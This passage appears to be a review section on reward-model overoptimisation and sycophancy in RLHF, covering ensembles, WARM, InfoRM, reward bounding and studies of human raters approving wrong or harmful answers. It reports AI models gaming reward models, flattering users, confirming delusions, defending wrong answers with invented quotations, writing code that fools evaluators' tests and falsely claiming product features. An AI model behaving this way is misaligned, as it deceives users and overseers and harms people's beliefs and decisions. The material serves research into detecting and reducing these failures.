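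Reward models trained on the same data but from different random starting values tend to agree about ordinary answers. Their mistakes on unusual answers may differ, in which case disagreement is a sign of danger. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models and compared three ways of combining the scores: the plain mean, the minimum, and

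mean − λ · variance

Here λ sets the price of disagreement. The table applies the three rules to invented scores, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Nonsense that one model overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Padding that all five overrate | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

The mean prefers the nonsense to the sound answer, and the two cautious rules don't. All three rules prefer the padding.

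Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and gave the final scores. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the cautious rules did not over-optimise, but the plain mean did on the noisy labels. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70% to 75% with noisy ones.

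In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it entirely also required a small KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. This fits the nonsense example, where removing the error would have allowed a much smaller β. Ensembles of four and five models did about equally well, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

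Training on comparisons creates a problem for ensembles, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. One model may score every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, and an ensemble that takes the lowest score for each answer then repeats that model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. A classifier trained on single votes doesn't need this term, because its scores already represent the log-odds of approval.

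They also tested ensembles on human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons, the standard deviation of the models' accuracy was below one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overestimate the same answers.

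Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were more diverse. In a test that used 3-billion-parameter reward models to choose summaries by best-of-n sampling, the summaries chosen by an ensemble from five separate pretraining runs beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and single models averaged 85.3%. These figures may be too high because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Pretraining five models also takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times.

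Even the more diverse ensembles didn't stop reward hacking. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. Policies rewarded for factual consistency instead wrote short, vague summaries that left out numbers, which made the summaries less likely to contradict the source.

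The ensemble in these tests averaged its members' scores. Used alone, only three of the five members led to the same surge in lists, so a cautious rule might have reduced it. Such a rule would have done less to limit the length of summaries, which grew under every member. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

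Running five large models during training also takes memory and computing time. Later designs share most of the network and train only small parts separately. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which one such design, with small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters, resisted reward hacking better than a design with separate output layers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate a reward's uncertainty without an ensemble.

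### Averaging the weights

In 2024 Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM (weight averaged reward models), which averages the parameters of several trained reward models into a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. If a score is a weighted sum of fixed features, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the scores. For deep networks this is only roughly true, and only when the models haven't moved far from a common starting point, so the method suits models that share a pretraining run. Because the averaged model gives only one score, the method also leaves no disagreement between models to penalise.

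In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested their reward model against WARM and the three types of ensemble on four language models and four test sets. In all sixteen combinations, their model won more often against WARM than against any of the ensembles. This suggests that WARM protects less against reward hacking than an ensemble, but the comparison is indirect and comes from researchers with a rival method.

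### Discarding what the choices don't need

The rival method, InfoRM, limits the information that the reward model can use. The model first compresses an answer into a list of numbers S, then computes the reward from S alone. Let X be the text of the answers and Y the human choice between them. Training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − κ · I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours numbers that help predict the choice. The second, weighted by κ, charges for anything else that S retains about the text.

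Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long texts, so Miao and colleagues optimise a bound. The model adds random noise to S, and training penalises the KL divergence between the distribution of the noisy numbers and a standard normal distribution. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a feature that shifts one number by m adds κ · m²/2 to the loss. Keeping the feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that.

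On held-out data of the kind it was trained on, InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model. With Llama-2-7B as the base, InfoRM scored 73.7% on helpfulness comparisons and the standard model scored 73.6%. InfoRM did better on unfamiliar data, scoring 68.7% on the public test set RewardBench, compared with 64.9% for the standard model. The next table shows how policies trained on InfoRM with Qwen2.5-7B did against others when GPT-4 judged pairs of answers. Comparisons not counted as wins or losses were ties.

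| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts: wins / losses | Harmlessness prompts: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 71% / 13% | 70% / 6% |
| Standard model with KL penalty | 62% / 15% | 30% / 38% |
| Ensemble, mean | 35% / 22% | 50% / 20% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 46% / 18% | 53% / 17% |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 45% / 20% | 53% / 17% |
| WARM | 58% / 15% | 58% / 14% |

InfoRM beat every other reward model but lost to the plain KL penalty on harmlessness prompts. Miao and colleagues report that reward hacking persisted on those prompts late in training. Among the ensembles, taking the mean of the scores worked best on this base model, whereas taking the minimum worked best on Llama-2-7B. The advantage that Coste and colleagues found for cautious rules, such as taking the minimum, may therefore depend on the setting.

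InfoRM's compressed representation can also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag answers with known symptoms, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. In the compressed representation, the flagged answers lay far from the starting policy's answers. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers were not a reliable sign of reward hacking.

They measured the distance by the Mahalanobis formula,

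D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

where s is the answer's representation, μ is the average over the starting policy's answers and Σ describes how those answers vary. The formula counts a deviation for more in a direction where answers normally vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first feature and 5 in the second. If the representations follow a normal distribution, 88% of ordinary answers would be at least as far out as the first case, but only about four in a million would be as far out as the second.

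An answer counts as an outlier if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be as far away. In the experiments, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and rose sharply as reward hacking set in, so a company could use it to decide when to stop training. The researchers also reduced the reward by a multiple of this distance. This beat using a KL penalty in InfoRM by 51% to 17% on helpfulness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, and by 32% to 28% on harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 both detected the hacking and judged quality, so any blind spot it has would affect all of these results.

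### Reshaping and constraining the reward

Other proposals leave the reward model alone and change how the optimiser uses its scores. One option, which attracted interest in 2025, is to put a ceiling on the reward:

bounded reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference answer))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that an answer beats a reference answer is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. A lead of 3 points gives 0.95 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995, so when this probability is used as the reward, there is little to gain from extreme scores.

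With the mediocre answer as the reference in the nonsense example, the bounded rewards are 0.73 for the good answer, 0.5 for the mediocre one and almost exactly 1 for the nonsense. With β = 0.23, the good answer makes up 73% of outputs and the nonsense 0.5%, whereas the unbounded reward produced 92% nonsense when it favored the good answer over the mediocre one equally strongly. But the nonsense still has the highest bounded reward, so its share rises to 30% when β is lowered to 0.05. The bound also gives excellent answers nearly the same reward even when their quality differs.

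Constraints address a problem with adding several rewards together. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, like those Meta used, an answer can lose two points of safety and still come out ahead by gaining one point of helpfulness. A company can instead require the average safety score to be at least some level c. The optimiser then maximises

r(helpfulness) + λ · (r(safety) − c)

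and the training program raises λ while the average is below c and lowers it, though never below zero, while the average is above. No gain in helpfulness can then buy a lower average. The same device can cap a vote-based reward at the level where held-out human judgement peaked. A constraint on an average still permits rare, serious violations, and the safety score is itself a proxy that the policy can exploit.

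### Searching for answers that fool the model

A company can look for a reward model's errors before it trains a policy. Zhang and colleagues used only the scores of top-ranked reward models to find gibberish that those models rate highly. A high public ranking is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will behave under optimisation.

Bukharin and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write readable answers that one reward model scores highly and others don't. When the reward models disagree this way, the high score is probably a mistake, so engineers can find likely errors without reading every answer. They can then add these answers to the reward model's training data as examples of bad ones. But the method can't find errors that all the reward models share, and retraining on the errors it finds doesn't guarantee that others will be fixed.

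### When the votes favour flattery

The difference between a reward model's score and an answer's true benefit has two parts:

score − benefit = (score − vote value) + (vote value − benefit)

The "vote value" is the score that a perfect predictor of people's votes would give. A reward model's score differs from the vote value because of limited data, noise and misleading features. The vote value differs from how much an answer helps people when they vote for answers that don't help them, for example because the answers flatter them.

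Suppose 80% of users approve of a flattering answer and 60% approve of a candid one that would help them more. The flattering answer then leads by 0.98 in log-odds. Five reward models trained on large samples of these votes might estimate this lead as 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.10. The variance of these estimates is 0.005, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 would reduce the lead by about 0.002, leaving the flattering answer well ahead. More votes would bring the estimates closer to 0.98 and to each other. These models agree because they have all learned the votes correctly, whereas the models that overrated lists shared a mistake.

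Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test flattery, but the limit follows from a general argument. Two populations could cast exactly the same votes even if flattering answers help people in one and harm them in the other. Any method that uses only votes would produce the same reward model for both, so that model must be wrong about at least one of them.

The argument applies to ensembles, averaged weights and InfoRM, because the first term of InfoRM's objective favours keeping whatever predicts people's choices, including flattery. New labels from the same users repeat the preference for flattery. Even a held-out human check would give no warning, because the proxy and human approval would rise together. Zhang and colleagues note that a flattering answer, unlike gibberish, may seem more helpful even to a careful reader.

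The KL penalty and the outlier penalty can limit the damage by keeping the policy close to a starting model that may flatter less, but this also limits useful changes. To tell flattery from help, a company needs evidence besides the votes, such as fact checks or ratings that users give after trying the advice.

### Repairing a reward with better evidence

One way to use such evidence is to correct an existing reward instead of learning a new one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person has written by hand and add a learned correction g:

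repaired reward = original reward + g

The system optimises a policy for the current reward, then asks people to compare the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one already in use. It fits g to the comparisons and repeats the process. These comparisons focus people's effort on the behaviour that the flawed reward currently encourages.

The loss for g has three terms. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the repaired reward. The second penalises corrections to either behaviour in pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The third penalises corrections to the behaviour people preferred in pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly.

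In one of the paper's examples, automated cars rewarded for average speed learn to block a motorway on-ramp. Suppose blocking the ramp scores 10, letting cars merge scores 6, and people prefer merging. The repair could raise the second score or lower the first. The third term favours lowering the first, on the assumption that most faulty rewards overrate bad behaviour rather than underrate good behaviour. Both penalties fade over the rounds in case that assumption is false.

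On a set of control tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. The tests didn't include language models, and their preferences were simulated from the true reward, so they contained noise but no systematic preference for bad behaviour. The obvious adaptation for a chatbot would start from a reward model trained on millions of votes and correct it with a few thousand careful judgements. This could reduce flattery, but only if the people making those judgements could recognise it.

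A company may learn more from written reasons than from another vote. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. With only two options, such a model can choose correctly for a bad reason. In one example, the critique praised the better structure of one answer about the French Revolution but missed the historical errors in the other, which the human reviewer had objected to. When the models chose correctly, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one 7-billion-parameter model.

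These figures come from an automatic comparison with human critiques, which may count some valid but different reasons as flaws. Wang and colleagues then gave a model extra reward when it chose correctly and its main points matched the human critique. This improved both models they trained. Human critiques are expensive, so they trained another model to predict the extra reward where no critique was available. The method makes it harder for a reward model to predict votes for the wrong reasons, but if reviewers praise an answer for its warmth, the reward model will learn to do the same.

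### Putting preferences into words

Auditors try to identify what the votes or the reward model favour, so that people can decide whether they want it. Suppose they find 1,000 pairs in which only one answer compliments the user, and that answer wins 620 times. Chance alone would seldom produce more than about 530 wins, so the votes favour either compliments or something that goes with them. If the reward model gives the complimenting answers an average winning chance of 75%, it exaggerates the preference already in the votes by 13 points. To find out whether the compliment itself matters, the auditors can add one to an answer, change nothing else, and see how much the reward model's score changes.

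Someone has to think of a feature, such as compliments, before checking for it. Movva and colleagues, in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), find and label such features automatically in data that people have already judged. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, call this method "bottom-up" and take the opposite approach. They ask a language model why someone might choose each of two options, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. For each dimension, they find the direction in a text model's representation that best matches it.

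These dimensions rule out some implausible explanations of a choice. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, small classes are a likelier reason than Brown's earlier place in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats every difference as an equally plausible cause. The dimensions also let people correct what the model has learned about them. After each choice, the system displays its inferences in plain language, and the person can confirm, remove or change them. The final model minimises

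prediction loss + (λ/2) · |θ|² + (μ/2) · |θ − θ̄|²

where θ holds the person's estimated preference on each dimension, θ̄ is the estimate from the person's edits, and μ sets how strongly the edits count.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran experiments on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. The model predicted new choices better when restricted to the named dimensions than when restricted to random ones, and the edits improved its accuracy further. Participants also preferred the profiles the method produced.

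For chatbots, this would let a user record that an answer was good because of its clear steps and not its compliments, which a thumbs-up can't express. But the experiments measured success by how well they predicted people's later choices, so an edit that removes the preference for flattery would count as an error if people kept choosing flattering answers. The named dimensions also captured only 6% of the variation among chatbot answers, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines, so such an audit could miss much of what a reward model has learned.

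## Raters who approve of wrong or harmful answers, 2022 to 2026

A reward model can predict votes perfectly and still train a chatbot badly if people vote for answers that mislead or harm them. The researcher Ajeya Cotra raised this worry in 2021, before there was much evidence for it. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback tended to pick the multiple-choice answer that matched the views a user had just stated. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. A chatbot could learn sycophancy in several ways, and it took further experiments to find out how much people's approval contributed.

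### What people's choices reward

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user said they liked it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often failed to correct the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

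To find out whether human choices reward such behaviour, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A feature φ was 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if there was no difference. The researchers then fitted the model

P(people prefer A) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

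where each weight α measures how much a feature helps an answer win when the others are equal. This simple model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors that raters would prefer an answer, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but strong optimisation can turn even a small advantage into a large one.

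A regression on existing data can't rule out that agreeable answers had some other merit that GPT-4 failed to label. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a direct test with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment, and the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored several replies. It preferred a sycophantic reply to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 found most believable, it preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

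The 95% figure overstates the problem because a correction without an explanation is less helpful, so the comparison with explained corrections is fairer. Crowd workers who judged the same pairs also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The researchers made the test difficult on purpose. They chose each sycophantic reply from 4,096 samples for its high reward, and they didn't let the workers look anything up. In one respect the test was easier than real voting, because the workers were judging replies to someone else's misconception, whereas a user who votes on a correction has just been told that they are wrong.

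### Whether optimisation makes it worse

Training on data that favors agreement doesn't necessarily make a model agree with users more. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often and conformed less to users' beliefs. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model began to repeat users' mistakes more often and give more biased feedback on their work.

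The researchers also built a less sycophantic reward model simply by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same network then consistently chose less sycophantic answers. It could evidently distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones to some extent, but gave truth too little weight by default. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The answer the ordinary reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the figure would have been about 25%.

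*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of when training on human feedback increases agreement. The central idea can be derived from the formula for the optimal policy. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that agree with the user. As β falls and 1/β grows, p changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of the others)

where both averages are over the answers the policy gives at that point. Agreement therefore rises whenever the agreeing answers score higher on average, even if the reward model has never treated agreement as a goal.

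Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting policy agrees 30% of the time. If 65% of users approve of the agreeing answer and 60% approve of the correction, the difference in log-odds is 0.21. With β = 0.1, the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 78%.

The rate also helps explain the mixed results for Claude 2. The averages depend on which answers a particular model produces. If its agreeing answers are sloppy and its corrections are well explained, the difference is negative and optimisation reduces agreement, but optimising against the same reward model increases it if the model has learned to agree eloquently.

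*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction based on the same analysis. Among all policies that agree with users no more than the starting policy did, it picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. If this is the same divergence used in the training objective, the correction means subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the example, subtracting 0.21 returns the share of agreeing answers to 30%. Training can still favour better answers both among those that agree with the user and among those that correct the user.

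The correction needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and it treats agreement with a user who is right the same as agreement with one who is wrong. It also leaves in place whatever level of agreement the starting policy had, and much of the sycophancy may already be there. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of open models, including SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. The largest single increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training added little or nothing on most measures, though the DPO stage raised one of Tülu 3's scores by 7.2 percentage points, mainly on philosophy topics.

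Sharma and colleagues also saw sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, and concluded that earlier training stages probably contributed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 language models in which "alignment tuning" amplified sycophancy. That term can cover both training on example answers and training on preferences, so the two findings needn't conflict. The example answers may also come from people or models that already favour agreement. Results from open models trained on published data sets don't establish how training on ordinary users' votes would affect a model.

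*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a comparison doesn't record whether an answer won by being better or by being more agreeable. This is true of more votes from the same people under the same conditions, but it is too strong a claim about all preference data. The crowd workers usually did prefer a well-explained correction, and raters with more time, expertise or access to sources would vote differently.

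### Answers that persuade without being right

Besides flattering raters, a model can win approval for a wrong answer by making it convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing, on two tasks for which they knew the correct result. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark.

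The researchers trained the question-answering model, based on Llama-2-7B, with two rewards. One was trained to imitate the judgements of people who had evaluated answers and arguments without a time limit. The other was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

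Human evaluators then judged answers the model gave before and after training, without knowing which were which, on 250 questions per task. The 35 evaluators for the question-answering task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. The ten programmers who judged the code had ten minutes per answer and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

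| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed human judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same problems. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

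People who read the over-optimised summaries could see that they were bad, but in this case a company that asked people to rate the answers would have seen approval rise and concluded that the model had improved.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The evaluators hadn't become lazy either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model got better at the tasks and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself.

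The evaluators' comments give some idea of what the models had learned. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, sometimes arguing for one choice and then choosing the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and it supported them with cherry-picked or invented evidence. In one case, made-up quotations about the economic benefits of open-access publishing persuaded an evaluator, who cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

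The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied on their tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations. This technique almost perfectly detects flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead by accident.

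The time limits favoured the model, because evaluators had three minutes for everything and an ordinary reader would need about fifteen for the passage alone. But users who click a thumbs up or down under an answer usually spend even less time. The models were also small, and for programming the rise in errors across the ten evaluators was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Persuasion can raise a model's ratings less when the model can already solve most of the problems, but such a model may also be more persuasive.

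### Advice that people rate highly

Unlike questions about a passage, many of the questions people bring to chatbots have no correct answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice on personal conflicts. They define social sycophancy as affirming the user's actions or self-image, which a model can do even while contradicting what the user said. For example, "You did what's right for you" is a sycophantic reply to "I think I did something wrong".

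Researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, using only posts where the community had blamed the poster. On average, eleven language models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, counting only replies that took a clear position.

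Three experiments tested how such advice affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

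| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People thus gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. In the live experiment, these replies also made people 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot with similar questions. The effect on apologising appeared both in participants' self-ratings and in letters they wrote to the other person in the dispute. In the letters, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

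Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its influence. A warm tone made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, so making a chatbot sound less warm is unlikely to help. The approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain why they made people less willing to apologise.

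These experiments have no neutral condition. According to the researchers' earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version of the chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the two groups could therefore come from approval making people more stubborn, from condemnation making them more apologetic, or from both. The ratings show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not that they would prefer it to tactful, balanced advice.

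In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, because the researchers had asked participants for ambiguous conflicts. The approving chatbot may therefore have been right in some cases. The experiments with imagined disputes avoid this problem because a community had already judged the behaviour, but participants had no relationship of their own at stake. The researchers did not follow up with participants in any of the three experiments to see whether they apologised.

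### Thumbs on real conversations

Laboratory ratings are a stand-in for the votes a deployed chatbot receives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined actual votes on conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai. The paper studied disempowerment, which it defines as a conversation leading users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk of disempowerment that a conversation creates.

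| Type of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or presents made-up information |
| Value judgement | The user regularly lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user hands over moral judgement systematically |
| Action | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

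Claude models rated the conversations, and more than 95% of their ratings on a test set were within one severity level of a human's. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential for distorting reality. Severe potential of the other two types was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

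Reality distortion usually began with a belief the user proposed, rather than a fact the AI invented. The AI emphatically confirmed the belief, and the user built on that confirmation. Some users came to believe that relatives and government agencies were jointly watching them. In the typical case of action distortion, the AI wrote complete messages to a partner or relative, and the user seemed to send them unchanged.

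The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. This held in every subject area, so the popularity of certain topics doesn't explain it.

The researchers also identified conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened, which they call actualised disempowerment. Signs included regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and actions based on a false belief, such as ending a relationship. Approval was well below the baseline when users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, but remained above it when they had adopted a false belief. Most of these users with false beliefs gave no sign of regret and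 continued to hold them.

Part of this contrast follows from the method, because the researchers often identified a harmful action by the user's regret, and someone who expresses regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is more informative because the definition doesn't require those users to be satisfied. It suggests that people can be harmed in this way, approve of the answer, and never find a reason to change their vote.

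The votes don't establish that disempowerment potential caused the approval. Each vote applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who vote also differ from those who don't. For example, the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, but Sharma and colleagues point out that better models make fewer plain mistakes. If fewer users vote to complain about mistakes as a result, emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the votes even if they haven't become more common.

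Finally, the researchers checked whether a reward model had picked up the users' apparent preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model of similar size, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to select the best. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little as the number of candidates grew. The reward model was therefore less biased toward such replies than the users' raw ratings would suggest. But it gave no protection against them, because it didn't reliably select replies that weren't disempowering, even though these were often available.

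### Rating after the consequences

If people misjudge an answer because they don't yet know its consequences, one remedy is to ask them later. *RLHS* (2025) tests a version of this idea, called hindsight simulation, with a chatbot that advises customers in a marketplace. The customer rates the advice after a simulation of what happens next, such as discovering what the product can do, instead of immediately as in standard training.

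An immediate rating reflects how much the customer expects to benefit, which depends partly on what the chatbot just claimed. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by recommending a better product or by making the same product sound better. If customers wait to rate the chatbot until they have seen the outcome, exaggerating no longer raises its rating.

The experiment confirmed this. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true benefit to customers fell, until customers were worse off than if they had got nothing. For instance, the chatbot learned to claim that a product had the 8K resolution a customer needed when it didn't. When trained with hindsight simulation, the chatbot admitted that the product lacked the feature, and the true benefit rose substantially. Even partial hindsight reduced the gap between satisfaction and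 benefit.

A marketplace suits the method unusually well, because the customer's needs are explicit and the customer can check whether the product meets them when it arrives. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a sister, the simulator has to predict how the sister will react, which makes it another proxy. If it predicts that confrontations will go better than they usually do, training will teach the chatbot to recommend confrontation, and the simulated users will still report that they are pleased.

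Asking users to rate an answer after they have seen the real outcome avoids this problem but is slow and expensive. Developers who used Cider Chat voted on 0.6% of answers. At that rate, if one voter in ten responded to a follow-up question a week later, a company would need more than three million answers to collect 2,000 delayed ratings. Those who respond may be the ones with the best or worst outcomes, which would bring back selection bias.

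Luck also adds noise to delayed ratings. If good advice works out 60% of the time and poor advice 50%, reliably detecting the difference takes nearly 400 ratings of each, and a chatbot seldom gives exactly the same advice twice.

The Claude data suggest that delayed votes would do most to correct a reward model that favours ready-made scripts, because people who sent a message they later regretted gave lower ratings once they had seen the result. People who had adopted a false belief still approved after acting on it, so a later vote would repeat the mistake. Only outside evidence, such as a fact check, could expose it.

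### Support or correction

Some of this approval may not be a mistake. Someone who describes a painful argument may want sympathy rather than a verdict, and a thumbs-up may correctly record that the answer was sympathetic. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others isn't harmful in itself, and that the high ratings in their data could reflect a lasting wish to defer. A chatbot that corrected everyone would also be substituting its own judgement for the user's.

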